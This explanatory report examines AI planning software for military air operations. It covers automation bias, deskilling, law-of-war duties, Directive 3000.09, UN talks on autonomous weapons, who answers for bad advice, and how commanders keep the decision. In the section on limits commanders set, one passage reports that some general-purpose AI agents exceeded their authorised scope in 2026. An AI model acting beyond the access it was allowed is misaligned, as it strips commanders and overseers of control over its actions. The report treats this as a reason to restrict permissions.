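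A good record can lead people to check a machine's advice less carefully, and planting errors in the advice during training addresses this directly. In a 2008 laboratory study of a simulated life-support system, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey let some trainees see their automated aid fail. Those trainees later checked its advice more thoroughly, but not enough to remove the risk of accepting bad advice. The Tornado inquiry likewise criticised training that neglected false alarms. The planted errors would need to resemble real ones, because an officer who has practised on obvious errors, such as tanks assigned to air missions, won't be much better at noticing a missing weather report.

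*Air Force should regard AI as readiness issue across critical career fields* (Stassis, 2026) reports that RAND has recommended a broader remedy, "just-in-time" AI training for Air Force officers. The proposal is untested. The West Point findings give it some support, since the cadets had more AI education than the civilians, but they don't show which part of that education helped.

### Losing the skill to plan

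Reviewing a plan well requires knowing how to make one, and officers who mostly approve software's plans will get less practice at making their own. The Australian Army Research Centre discusses a related worry, that soldiers who hand difficult choices to a machine may become worse at making them. The philosopher Shannon Vallor calls this "moral deskilling". No study seems to have measured a loss of planning skill among military staff.

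In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations done without AI, the doctors found growths 28.4 per cent of the time before the clinics introduced it and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study was observational, so differences between the patients or a heavier workload may account for some of the fall, but it suggests that skilled people can lose some of their ability within months of starting to use AI.

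A wing might not notice such a loss. If its officers went from catching all three bad plans in every 100 to catching only one, the share of accepted plans that were valid would fall only from 100 to about 98 per cent. The damage would appear when jamming cut off the software and the officers had to find somewhere for twelve fighters to land without its help. Regular exercises without the tool, scored the same way each time, would reveal the decline earlier and give the officers some of the practice they had lost.

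## What law and military doctrine require of the commander

Officers who have lost the skill to plan are still responsible for the plans they approve. None of the main treaties on the conduct of war sets a different standard for decisions made with software. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which has a mandate from states to protect people affected by war, also holds in its *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that the people who use a system, not the system itself, must comply with the law.

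### Precautions and the choice of airfield

The commander's main legal duties are in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and must choose weapons and methods that avoid or at least minimise harm to civilians. They may not launch an attack if they should expect civilian harm that is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. They must call off an attack if it becomes clear that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive.

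These duties apply to planners as well as commanders. A staff officer who turns an AI's draft into a strike plan still has her own duties, even if a general approves the plan.

"Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances. When Britain ratified the protocol in 1998, it declared that commanders have to decide on the basis of information reasonably available to them at the time, and American military lawyers apply a similar test. An investigator should therefore judge an officer on what she could have known at the time. Software may raise that standard, because an officer whose tool can fetch a recent satellite picture of the target in five seconds will struggle to argue that she had no time to look.

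The protocol defines an attack as an act of violence against the adversary, so choosing a runway for twelve fighters isn't one. The general duty to take constant care to spare civilians still applies, as does Article 58, which requires a state to avoid, as far as feasible, placing military objectives in or near densely populated areas. An airport beside a city may have the longest open runway, but fighters parked there can make it a lawful target. A basing model that counts only fuel and parking space would rank that airport highly, and one that counts only distance might select a runway in a neutral country, which would normally have to intern the aircraft and their crews.

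Articles 86 and 87 also require commanders to make sure that their subordinates know the law, and to prevent and punish breaches. A commander shares responsibility for a breach if she had information indicating that it was coming and did not take the feasible steps within her power to stop it.

### Which states the treaties bind

The Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, makes part of this criminal law. Under Article 28, a military commander can be guilty of crimes committed by forces under her effective control if she knew or should have known about them and failed to act. Several of the main air powers have joined neither treaty.

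| State | Party to Additional Protocol I | Party to the Rome Statute |
|---|---|---|
| United States | No | No |
| United Kingdom | Yes | Yes |
| China | Yes | No |
| Russia | Yes | No |
| Ukraine | Yes | Yes, since 2025 |
| Israel | No | No |
| Iran | No | No |

The United States and Türkiye are the only NATO members that are not parties to the protocol. Customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty, still requires both countries to take feasible precautions. The United States accepts that duty but disputes parts of the protocol, so officers from two allied countries could work on the same plan under somewhat different rules.

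### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon also has a policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09. Ashton Carter, then deputy defence secretary, issued the first version in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), which replaced it in January 2023, requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

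In a 2018 paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons, the United States explained that the right level of human judgment varies with the weapon and the situation, and that people can exercise that judgment in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon. This doesn't require a person to approve every shot. A ship's captain, for example, may exercise judgment by switching on a defensive gun that then fires at incoming missiles by itself.

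The US Department of Defense directive on autonomy in weapons systems requires senior officials to review most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. It also requires anyone who authorises, directs or operates such a weapon to do so with appropriate care and to follow the law of war, treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement, according to *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023).

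On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline passed on 3 September, and no new version appears to have become public by early December, so the 2023 text is the latest that outsiders can confirm. A 2023 law requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any change within 30 days, but not to tell the public.

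The Pentagon began reorganising before a new text was in place. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in October, and *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a memo two months later set deadlines for the work.

### Whether the directive covers advice

The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous system is meant to engage only targets that an operator has selected. The directive doesn't cover unarmed platforms.

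| What the software does | Who selects the target | Probable status |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks runways for twelve fighters | There is no target | Outside the directive |
| Ranks weapons for use against a target | An officer | Outside, unless the software counts as part of a weapon system |
| Guides armed uncrewed aircraft to chosen targets | An officer | Part of a semi-autonomous weapon system |
| Chooses targets for armed uncrewed aircraft and attacks them | The software | Part of an autonomous weapon system |

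The second row is open to dispute. Under the directive, a semi-autonomous weapon may cue possible targets to an operator and prioritise targets that the operator has selected. The Pentagon's dictionary defines a weapon system broadly, as one or more weapons with all the related equipment, services and people needed to use them. A lawyer could argue that the weapon-matching software in DASH-2 is related equipment. But a program that advises on dozens of different weapons doesn't fit easily into any one weapon system, so the narrower reading, which excludes the software, seems more natural.

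Even under the broad reading, such software would not need review by the senior officials, because semi-autonomous weapons are generally exempt. It would be subject to rules requiring realistic testing and displays that trained operators can readily understand. Those rules would be useful for any planning tool.

CSIS wants the Pentagon to treat the software that runs a kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to attacking it, as a weapon system. This would close a loophole, since a program that picks the target and the weapon may affect the outcome more than the missile's own guidance does. But it is hard to decide where the chain starts. A weather program and a fuel database both influence an attack, and few people would want senior officials to review every update to them. A workable rule might cover software that proposes a target or a weapon, but not software that only supplies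 facts.

*The Pentagon's autonomous weapons definitions don't need an overhaul*, published by Just Security in July 2026, favours tighter definitions over a new directive. It describes people routinely confusing semi-autonomous weapons, operator-supervised weapons and "agentic warfare". Tighter definitions would help a squadron whose planning tool can also send orders to uncrewed aircraft, because a software update could move the tool from the table's second row to its third.

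American targeting doctrine may change faster than the directive. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report, the Pentagon revised the doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it. A new chapter on the future envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and warns that the speed of war may require completely autonomous systems. It also acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for ethical guidelines without supplying them. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The official was describing present practice, so this need not contradict the chapter's account of a possible future. The document is unclassified, but the Pentagon has not published it, so outsiders cannot check how much the doctrine has changed.

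### Delegation in doctrine

Under American joint doctrine, commanders can delegate authority to subordinates but remain responsible for the result. An air component commander who gives a wing commander distributed control is trusting a person, whom she can question, overrule or relieve of command.

A program has no rank and cannot receive authority in this sense. If a general lets its recommendations take effect without reading them, doctrine treats the decisions as the general's own. The general may tell a subordinate to approve routine recommendations within set limits, because the subordinate can be responsible for them.

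### Britain, NATO and China

British policy covers advisory software more directly than the American directive. The Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) applies to military AI in general. It requires the ministry to establish clear human responsibility for each system's outcomes and to ensure that relevant people understand the system and its outputs well enough for their role. For weapons that identify, select and attack targets, it requires "context-appropriate human involvement", which is about as flexible as the American phrase. JSP 936, a 2024 rulebook, sets out procedures for applying the policy and requires parts of the ministry to appoint senior officers responsible for AI. An investigator could therefore ask a named official why a British squadron had a particular planning tool.

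NATO adopted six principles for responsible use of AI in 2021 and kept them when it revised its strategy in 2024. They include clear human responsibility, outputs that people can understand and trace, and the ability to switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly. The principles are commitments by allies, not enforceable law. NATO's operational command bought a version of Maven in 2025, so its staff now use the kind of software that the principles cover.

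China's 2021 position paper on military AI calls for weapons to remain under human control and for people to be able to suspend them at any time. A Chinese paper for the UN talks in 2022 classed an autonomous weapon as unacceptable only if it is lethal, acts without human intervention throughout its task, is impossible to stop, strikes indiscriminately and changes its own behaviour through learning in ways people didn't expect. Few weapons would meet all five conditions, and a planning tool that can't fire anything would meet almost none. Neither paper covers how much the Chinese air force lets its commanders rely on software.

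### The UN talks at the end of 2026

The main talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. The treaty's expert group adopted a final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, and its chair later presented the report at the United Nations. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) urged governments to negotiate a new treaty within one year, based on that report.

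At the November conference in Geneva, Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the conference agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to binding rules. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) attributes the failure to Russia, which blocked formal negotiations. Activists quoted by ABC News also blamed the United States.

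A treaty in 2028 would probably not cover advisory software. The expert group's mandate concerned lethal autonomous weapon systems (United Nations, 2025), which Human Rights Watch describes as weapons that select and engage targets based on sensor processing rather than human input. A weapon falls outside that description if an officer chooses the target after reading a recommendation, even if she gives the choice little thought.

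Dorsey, Bo and colleagues, academics who study military AI, pointed out to the UN that debate over the past decade had largely centred on autonomous weapons. They did so in a separate process on military AI in general, which the General Assembly began in December 2024. The United Nations' *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2025) summarises what governments submitted but creates no obligations. A 2023 political declaration led by the United States expressly includes decision-support systems, but it is not binding either.

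### What the ICRC wants from decision-support tools

The ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* lists decision-support systems, autonomous weapons and cyber operations as three military uses of AI that pose significant risks, but it doesn't ask for a ban on decision-support systems. The ICRC's *Artificial intelligence in military decision making* (2024) says a system's output can inform a legal decision, such as whether a target is lawful, but must not replace human judgment. The ICRC also wants states to legally review decision-making software when it affects how they use weapons. If states followed this advice, the weapon-matching tools that the American directive probably doesn't cover would still need a legal review.

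The ICRC points out in its submission that data from before a war can quickly become unreliable as the enemy adapts, and that an error in one tool can spread through a chain of them, as it might among the three linked programs at MASH. It also warns that automation bias can leave a person approving attacks as a "human rubber stamp". But it sees possible benefits too, such as software that alerts forces to civilians nearby or helps choose a weapon that would harm fewer of them.

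Geairon (2026), on the ICRC's law and policy blog, is concerned with what these systems let decision-makers foresee, compare and justify. Suppose software drafts ten plans and shows a commander only the three most likely to succeed. If the fourth would do nearly as well with far less danger to civilians, she can't choose it because she doesn't know it exists. Article 57 requires her to take feasible precautions in choosing methods of attack, and she could meet that duty better if the software also showed her the plan with the lowest expected civilian harm.

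If a model's score included a fixed penalty for each expected civilian death, like the earlier penalty for each lost aircraft, whoever set the penalty would decide much of what counts as excessive before anyone knew the target. Dorsey (2025), in *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting*, argues that over-reliance on such models can displace the contextual judgment that the law requires and make civilian harm seem normal. An estimate of expected deaths is still useful if the commander weighs it against the advantage of the particular attack.

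The ICRC's interpretations are influential but do not bind governments. The ICRC asks for human judgment in decisions that endanger people affected by the conflict, which could include moving fighters to a city airport. Many tasks around a damaged base could still be automated, such as setting the order in which twelve aircraft refuel.

### Who is responsible when accepted advice is wrong

Suppose the officer accepts a recommendation to send the twelve fighters to an airfield that has no fuel, and the enemy destroys them on the ground. Losing the aircraft would not break the law of war, but the service would investigate whether she neglected her duty, whether her staff failed to update the fuel records, and whether the official who approved the tool knew that it did not account for out-of-date records.

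A commander whose strike hits civilians may have breached the duty to verify the target if she had time to check and did not. A planner who saw that the coordinates were nine years old and said nothing may have breached it too. But war crimes generally require intent or knowledge, and lawyers disagree about whether recklessness is enough, so an honest mistake is rarely a crime, even if it was careless. The state remains responsible for what its armed forces do, and under the protocol it may have to pay compensation.

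Developers have had strong protection in American courts. After the Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, relatives of some of the victims sued the US government and companies that helped build the Aegis system. A federal appeals court rejected their claims in *Koohi v. United States* (1992), reasoning that neither the government nor its contractors owed a duty of care to people harmed by force in combat. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay the families $61.8 million without accepting legal liability.

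Pilots' families face a different obstacle if they sue the manufacturer. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the US Supreme Court protected makers of military equipment from liability for design defects if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the maker disclosed the dangers it knew about. The case concerned a helicopter hatch. The test is harder to apply to a planning program that its developers retrain every week, because a court might struggle to identify which specifications the government approved.

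The official who approves a planning tool is the easiest person to overlook, because she may have changed jobs before anything goes wrong. If she saw the tool fail in cloudy weather and approved it without telling the squadrons, she may deserve more blame than a battle manager who trusted it under pressure.

### The responsibility-gap argument

The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the idea of a responsibility gap in 2004. He argued that people cannot fairly be held responsible for a learning machine's actions if they can neither control nor predict them. Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons in 2007. He argued that a just war requires someone to be responsible for each death. In his view, the programmer did not choose the target, the commander could not foresee the choice, and nobody can meaningfully punish a machine. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons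 would be unethical.

His argument applies less strongly to advice, because an officer sees the proposed action and can refuse it. It still has some force if she sees only the conclusion and has no practical way to check it. Her approval is then evidence that she made the decision, but not that she could have foreseen its flaws.

Charles Dunlap, a retired US Air Force major general and law professor, argued in 2016 that existing law is enough to hold people accountable for autonomous weapons. A commander who uses a weapon without taking reasonable care to understand it can already face military justice. The same reasoning applies to planning software. A commander who knew that a tool ignored the weather, but used it under thick cloud anyway, could not use the software's complexity as an excuse.

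"Command responsibility" has two meanings. In military doctrine, a commander is responsible for everything her unit does. In criminal law, the term covers a commander's failure to prevent or punish crimes by subordinates. Software is not a subordinate and cannot commit a crime, so a planning tool's error doesn't by itself trigger the criminal rule. Under doctrine, the commander can still lose her career over the error, even if there is no crime for a court to try.

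This gap existed before AI. In October 2015 an American AC-130 gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. Technical failures and human errors had led the crew to mistake it for another building. The US military disciplined 16 people but brought no criminal charges because it judged the attack unintentional. Planning software could make such cases more common because more people would each have a small part in a mistake. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has proposed making states pay for serious harm by autonomous weapons even when no individual committed a crime. Her proposal could extend to AI advice, which would give governments a financial reason to test the tools properly.

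The commander can also be blamed too much. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed for the failure of an automated system they barely controlled. Doctrine makes this easy because there is always a commander to hold responsible. If a commander's superiors gave her 20 seconds to review each plan and a screen that did not show the dates of the underlying data, they should share the blame for what she approved.

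## How far to delegate, and how commanders keep the decision

Under military doctrine, a commander answers for every plan she approves, even if software wrote most of it. People close to these tools disagree about how much she should leave to the software. Some would let software decide wherever it does better than people. Others want it to prepare options, as a staff officer does. Critics want tighter limits because they expect approval to become a formality at high speed.

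### Letting software decide where it does better

Frank Kendall, the civilian head of the US Air Force from 2021 to 2025, said at a Mitchell Institute discussion in July 2026 that the service should "let the AI do it" once AI is better than a person at deciding whom to kill. Military Times' *Let the AI do it* (2026) lists his conditions. The service must be confident in the software, test that it does what its designers intended and give it specific rules. Operators need training and many chances to practise, and the software must start out better than a person at their best.

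That last condition is demanding. The best DASH-3 tool beat the human planners by 49 percentage points, but this wouldn't satisfy Kendall's test because the organisers had taken those planners outside their normal training.

If software did pass, keeping a person in charge would have a drawback. Suppose the software picks a bad airfield three times in 100 and a battle manager does so ten times in 100. Leaving the decision to the battle manager would cause seven extra mistakes per 100 decisions, and some of them could kill pilots. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* adds that keeping a human in every loop has never been standard practice when people delegate to machines, and that it can overload decision-makers and increase the risk of accidents. F/A-18 pilots, for example, keep their hands off the control stick while a carrier's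 catapult launches them.

Kendall offers limited evidence for his argument. He rode in an F-16 under AI control and judged the software as good as the experienced pilot in the other aircraft. Whenever the F-16 sank to its 10,000-foot floor, the software made it climb and resume the manoeuvre. Staying above a fixed height is easy to score, but a choice between saving the afternoon's mission and saving aircraft for the next day is much harder to score, because the better choice depends on what the commander wants. Kendall's test therefore suits tasks with an agreed measure of success, such as setting the order in which twelve fighters refuel.

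Kendall doesn't seem to want to remove people from the process altogether. In ChinaTalk's March 2026 *Iran and the DIB with SecAF Frank Kendall*, he said it was good to prevent "completely autonomous lethality with no human in the loop", but through law and regulation rather than contracts with individual companies. In 2023 he had pointed out that governments enforce laws against people, not machines. These remarks are compatible with his July position if people set the rules and answer for them while software makes individual choices within them. He didn't make clear how broad those choices could be.

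### Software as a staff officer

Colonel Ohlund, who directed the DASH and MASH experiments, wants computers to "ruminate over every possible multi-domain effect", meaning every combination of air, space, cyber and other actions. The commander would then choose from what Ohlund called a "menu of decisions", according to DefenseScoop.

The best argument for this arrangement is that staffs have always discarded most ideas and brought generals only a few, so software that considers more ideas before shortening the list could give generals a better choice. In Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*, retired General Joseph Votel, who led US Central Command from 2016 to 2019, recalled leaving a lot of information unused because there weren't enough analysts. In the same article, David Deptula of the Mitchell Institute accepts AI that supports an attack but distinguishes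 it from AI that controls one.

The comparison with a staff officer is weaker when the general asks about rejected options. A good staff officer can explain why she rejected an airfield, and a general who has worked with her for a year knows whether she tends to be cautious. Planning software can offer something similar only if its designers make it record which options it rejected and why.

Major General Claude, the Space Force's representative on the same project, had several reasons for keeping a person in the loop. Most concerned the 2025 software. Some of its options weren't viable, some needed a little more work, and the programmers had no time to build in checks. Better software would deal with his complaints about viability, and he expected later versions to take account of details such as the weather. But he also told The War Zone that however much the service automates, a human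 must at some point "decide this is the right thing to do".

### When approval becomes a formality

Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, distinguish between time pressure caused by the situation and time pressure imposed by superiors. A nuclear attack is an example of the first kind, since missiles usually arrive less than 30 minutes after launch. Software might detect the launch sooner, but officers could need all the time gained to check that it was right.

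Gaza may be an example of pressure from superiors. Unnamed Israeli sources described a rise from 50 targets a year to 100 a day, and one said that superiors judged staff by how many targets they generated. If these accounts are accurate, the army created much of the time pressure.

Amoroso and colleagues also describe an incentive to accept the software's advice. An officer who wrongly overrules the software will take the blame personally, whereas one who accepts bad advice can blame the software. Even an officer with plenty of time therefore has a reason to accept.

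*AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) focuses more on testing. It reports that in 2024 evaluations at the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, Maven identified objects correctly 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Maven may have improved since, but Kane and Chaudhry found no newer public figures. The Pentagon cut the staff of its operational testing office roughly in half in 2025 and now wants new AI models in use within 30 days of release. Chaudhry works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, but the article supports wider military adoption. Kane and Chaudhry would keep a model out of targeting until tests had shown how its accuracy compared with that of analysts.

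*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report by the advocacy group ARI, goes further and says that "on the loop" supervision collapses under realistic conditions. That claim is too strong, because the cadets and Israeli personnel in experiments often resisted a machine's advice. An overloaded officer might just as easily reject all the machine's plans as accept them all. Either way, she is no longer judging each plan, which is the critics' main worry.

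Most of their examples concern targets rather than airfields. But the problem can arise wherever software makes more recommendations than people can read.

### Three hundred options for each problem

According to the Department of War, two companies in DASH-2 each produced more than 6,000 options for roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 options per problem. An officer who spent 30 seconds on each option would need about two and a half hours to read one company's options for one problem, and about 50 hours for all 20 problems.

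No officer will read all 300 options for a problem. If she reads only the top ten, she spends five minutes and sees about 3 per cent of the list. She then leaves most of the choice to the ranking, because it determined which 290 options she didn't see.

That may be harmless if the ranking reflects what she wants. But suppose it doesn't account for whether a plan keeps fighters in reserve, which matters a great deal to her. If the plan she would like best is equally likely to be anywhere on the list, it has only a one in 30 chance of being in the top ten. Extra reviewers wouldn't solve this, because although fifty officers could read all 6,000 options in an hour, someone would still have to compare their favourites.

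### How a commander loses part of the decision

A commander can lose part of a decision even if no order changes. In *Losing the Loop*, Annett and Giordano (2026) argue that as software becomes more autonomous, human influence moves to the people who design and authorise it. They also claim that Directive 3000.09 requires human involvement in every engagement, which is stronger than its wording. At the damaged base, a commander could lose part of a decision in several ways.

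The AI's objective may not be the commander's own. For example, an engineer may have set the penalty for losing an aircraft months earlier. A software update that gives more weight to saving fuel could send the same twelve fighters to different airfields, even though the commander's intent has not changed.

The data can have a similar effect. If a clerk on an island stops updating the missile count, the software may keep recommending an airfield that has none left. Annett and Giordano also warn that staff may judge the results using the same data that produced the plan. A database that lists all twelve fighters as safely landed will make the plan look successful, even if none of them can fly again that day.

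The software may exclude some options before a commander sees them. For example, a developer might set a minimum runway length that allows for a wet surface, which on a dry day would exclude a runway that any of the pilots would accept. *The Autonomous Conductor?*, by the Canadian peace organisation Project Ploughshares, warns that decision-support tools can narrow the options a commander believes she has. She can't detect this by studying the displayed options more carefully.

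The order of the list matters too. Amoroso and colleagues cite anchoring, the tendency for later judgments to stay close to the first suggestion. A plan that scores 81 will appear above one that scores 80, even if the fuel estimates are too rough to distinguish them. Software could show such plans as tied.

Finally, somebody decides how much time the officer gets to review the AI's advice. A headquarters that grades wings on their average approval time will get faster approvals, even if it never tells anyone to skip a check.

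### Limits the commander sets beforehand

Nobody appears to have published a trial of safeguards against these problems in fighter planning. The evidence for the safeguards comes from doctrine, planning models, accidents and studies in other fields, so air forces should test them before relying on them.

A commander can start by setting risk limits that every recommendation must stay within. According to Global Security Review's *Why the First AI War Is Still a Human Struggle*, the US Army's targeting manual already makes commanders the final authority on acceptable risk. RAND's method of raising a risk ceiling step by step shows that an optimiser can work within such limits.

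The drawback is that the commander must choose her limits before she knows the situation, and a strict limit may rule out the only good plan. She must also specify whether a limit applies to each aircraft or to the whole group. If each of twelve aircraft has a 1 per cent chance of running out of fuel, and the risks are independent, the chance that at least one runs out is 1 − 0.99¹², or about 11 per cent. To keep that chance to 1 per cent, she would need a limit of less than 0.1 per cent per aircraft.

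A commander can also delegate according to how easily people can undo a decision. Software might change the refuelling order without asking, because an officer can change it back. Sending four fighters beyond the range of every airfield but one would need approval. But a reversible step can become irreversible as fuel runs down. A turn towards an airfield may be easy to undo for ten minutes and impossible after that, so the rule needs a time limit as well as a list of permitted actions. This approach seems sensible, but it is supported by reasoning rather than experiments.

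Any permission to act on the software's advice without further approval should expire. It could end after six hours, when the original emergency is over, or when the developer changes the program. Kane and Chaudhry point out that today's general-purpose models change every few months, so a single test before fielding is a poor basis for permanent permission. An expiring permission may lapse during a crisis, when the commander is hard to reach. She can reduce that risk by naming a deputy who can renew the permission.

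Some general-purpose AI agents exceeded their authorised scope in 2026. This matters for a planning tool built from similar agents with access to email, databases or the tasking order, but has little bearing on an optimiser that ranks runways and can't send messages. The planning tool should have only the network permissions its task requires, because telling it to stay within its task may not be enough.

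### What the officer sees

An officer can compare three plans properly only if they differ in ways that matter. The software could show three such plans instead of the three with the highest scores: the best overall, the best that avoids the first plan's main airfield, and the best that keeps four fighters in reserve. RAND's air attack test gives this some support, because when the analysts asked for an equally good plan that was easier to fly, the optimiser found one. However, the third plan may score well below dozens that the officer never sees. Someone must also choose which differences count, so the officer should be able to ask for plans that differ in other ways.

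Each plan should state the assumptions it depends on most. The software can find these by changing one input at a time and noting which changes would make it rank a different plan first. For the damaged base, the result might be "This plan fails if the second airfield has fewer than 16 missiles (count updated yesterday at 18:00)." The officer can check that. Reading takes time, so a list of 40 assumptions would be almost as useless as none. The method also can't reveal a factor the software lacks, such as cloud in DASH-2. Studies of explanations support the idea only indirectly, since they didn't establish that people caught more bad plans.

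### Checking, rejecting and recording

A check is much more useful if it doesn't rely on the software's own data. In the example above, the officer could call the airfield and ask someone to count the missiles. At Minab, where outdated coordinates were reportedly to blame, a second reviewer using the same record would probably have missed the error too.

Amoroso and colleagues worry that checking will cancel the time saved. That depends on the number of plans. In DASH-3, software cut planning from about 19 minutes to less than one, so an officer who made a two-minute call would still save most of that time. If she handled six taskings an hour and made two such calls for each, she would spend 24 minutes of every hour on the phone and would need help or fewer taskings.

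The tool also needs an independent check before it enters service. Kane and Chaudhry want universities and federally funded research centres to test military AI against human analysts and to repeat the tests for each new version. This would take money and time, and the centres would need access to classified data. The 2024 Maven evaluation shows such a comparison is possible.

Officers have a real right to reject advice only if doing so won't harm their careers. Rejecting a plan should take no more clicks or paperwork than accepting it, and superiors should examine bad acceptances as closely as bad rejections. They also shouldn't reward officers for the number of plans they approve, which the Israeli source said his superiors did with targets. Officers who can reject plans more freely will also reject some good ones, as the earlier reviewer example showed.

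Decision logs would show how officers use that right. A log should record which options the software displayed, which it discarded, what the officer opened, how long she took and what happened afterwards. Kendall has suggested using simulations to examine whether operators' interventions were necessary, which would require much of the same information. Such logs are missing, and Kane and Chaudhry write that nobody can say how many of Maven's identifications during the Iran campaign were correct.

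Officers may write logs with a future investigator in mind, and a headquarters that uses the logs to find its slowest reviewers will recreate the time pressure they were meant to expose. It would be better to use the logs mainly for training and to examine individual records only after a serious mistake.

### A plan that works without AI

Before take-off, the squadron could prepare a one-page list of airfields for different fuel states and tell every flight lead which to use if communications fail. The staff would have to update the list each day and practise using it, and the list would often produce a worse plan than the software.

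A simple plan can still be good enough to land the aircraft. In RAND's test, a rule that scheduled the most important mission first produced a plan within 17 per cent of the best possible one. A computer applied that rule to 50 missions, but a person could apply a similar one to three flights. The Polish colonoscopy study gives a reason to practise this regularly.

### One recommendation at the damaged base

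Suppose the attack craters the runway at 14:00. Within a minute, the software recommends that the first flight of four, which is short of fuel, land at the nearest open airfield. It recommends that the other eight aircraft refuel from a tanker and land at a second airfield, where they can rearm for the afternoon's mission. The times and numbers are invented, and the division of authority follows American doctrine as far as possible. Another theatre could divide authority differently.

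The lead of the first flight can reach only one runway, so she goes there without waiting for approval and tells the battle manager. The operations centre has standing permission to turn a tanker towards aircraft in trouble, and an officer there does so immediately because the tanker can still turn back.

At 14:03 the recommendation reaches the squadron commander. She knows that one of the eight remaining fighters has a fault and can't refuel from a tanker, but has enough fuel to reach the nearest airfield. She moves it to the first group, which changes the plan to five aircraft at the nearest airfield and seven at the second. She can decide which of her aircraft are fit for a task, but she can't cancel the afternoon's mission.

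The wing staff receive the revised plan at 14:05. The screen lists the second airfield's ability to load missiles as a main assumption, so a logistics officer calls to check. The missile loaders left the day before, so the fighters could land there but couldn't rearm.

The wing commander stops that part of the plan because it relies on ground support that her wing can't provide in time. She doesn't choose a new combat mission. Her staff correct the record and run the software again. It now recommends sending four of the seven aircraft to a third airfield, which has loaders but only four parking spaces, and the other three to the second airfield. If all four are ready by 16:00, they could still fly a smaller version of the mission.

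The plan reaches the operations centre at 14:10. It would keep the tanker away from another wing's aircraft for an hour and cancel their mission. The officer running the day's flying can approve changes within the air component commander's limits, but under those limits, cancelling another unit's mission requires the general's approval.

The general asks for the best plan that doesn't affect the other wing's mission. The software finds one that releases the tanker after 20 minutes but gives up the damaged base's afternoon mission. He approves it and keeps the four rearmed fighters in reserve in case of a second attack, and his reason is entered in the log. The software had ranked this plan below the one that saved the afternoon mission because the software assigned no value to keeping fighters in reserve.

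The battle manager sends the orders at 14:13. If she sees that another aircraft has blocked a runway, she can hold the affected fighters while she asks the centre for a new decision.

| Person | May change | May approve | May stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight lead | Her flight's destination in an emergency | An emergency landing | An instruction her fuel won't allow |
| Squadron commander | Which of her aircraft take which task | Swaps within the squadron | The use of an unfit aircraft |
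| Wing commander | The ground support her wing provides | The use of her ground crews and supplies | Any part of the plan that relies on support she can't provide |
| Battle manager | Routes and timing | Only what a superior has delegated | An order that has become unsafe, until the centre answers |
| Operations centre | The tasking order and tanker assignments | Changes within the general's limits | Any part of the plan within those limits |
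| Air component commander | The mission and the limits | Exceptions to the limits | The whole plan |

The software has no row because it can only propose.

The orders went out seven minutes before 14:20, the deadline for the seven fighters to commit to an airfield. If nobody had answered by then, the squadron's fallback list would have sent them to the second airfield, where they would have been safe but unable to rearm. If the link to the operations centre had failed, a wing commander with distributed control could have approved the move and cancelled the afternoon's mission herself, but she couldn't have kept another wing's tanker.

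### Does a slower decision lose the battle?

An opponent that lets software decide might act while these people are still talking. Kendall raised this objection in 2023, saying, "If the human is in the loop, you will lose." The U.S. Air Force's *DAF leaders emphasize adapting AI for warfighting success* reports that he said in the same speech that people could supervise the software but would lose if they tried to intervene.

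He is right about decisions in which review takes up most of the available time. Nobody can approve each turn in a dogfight or each shot at a group of missiles seconds from a ship. Commanders handle such cases by deciding beforehand. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the office that rewrote the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, gives the example of the Phalanx, a ship's defensive gun. He told Jordan Schneider, in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, that an operator can switch on its automatic mode when too many threats are approaching. The flight lead's fuel rule and the centre's standing permission to turn a tanker are also decisions made beforehand.

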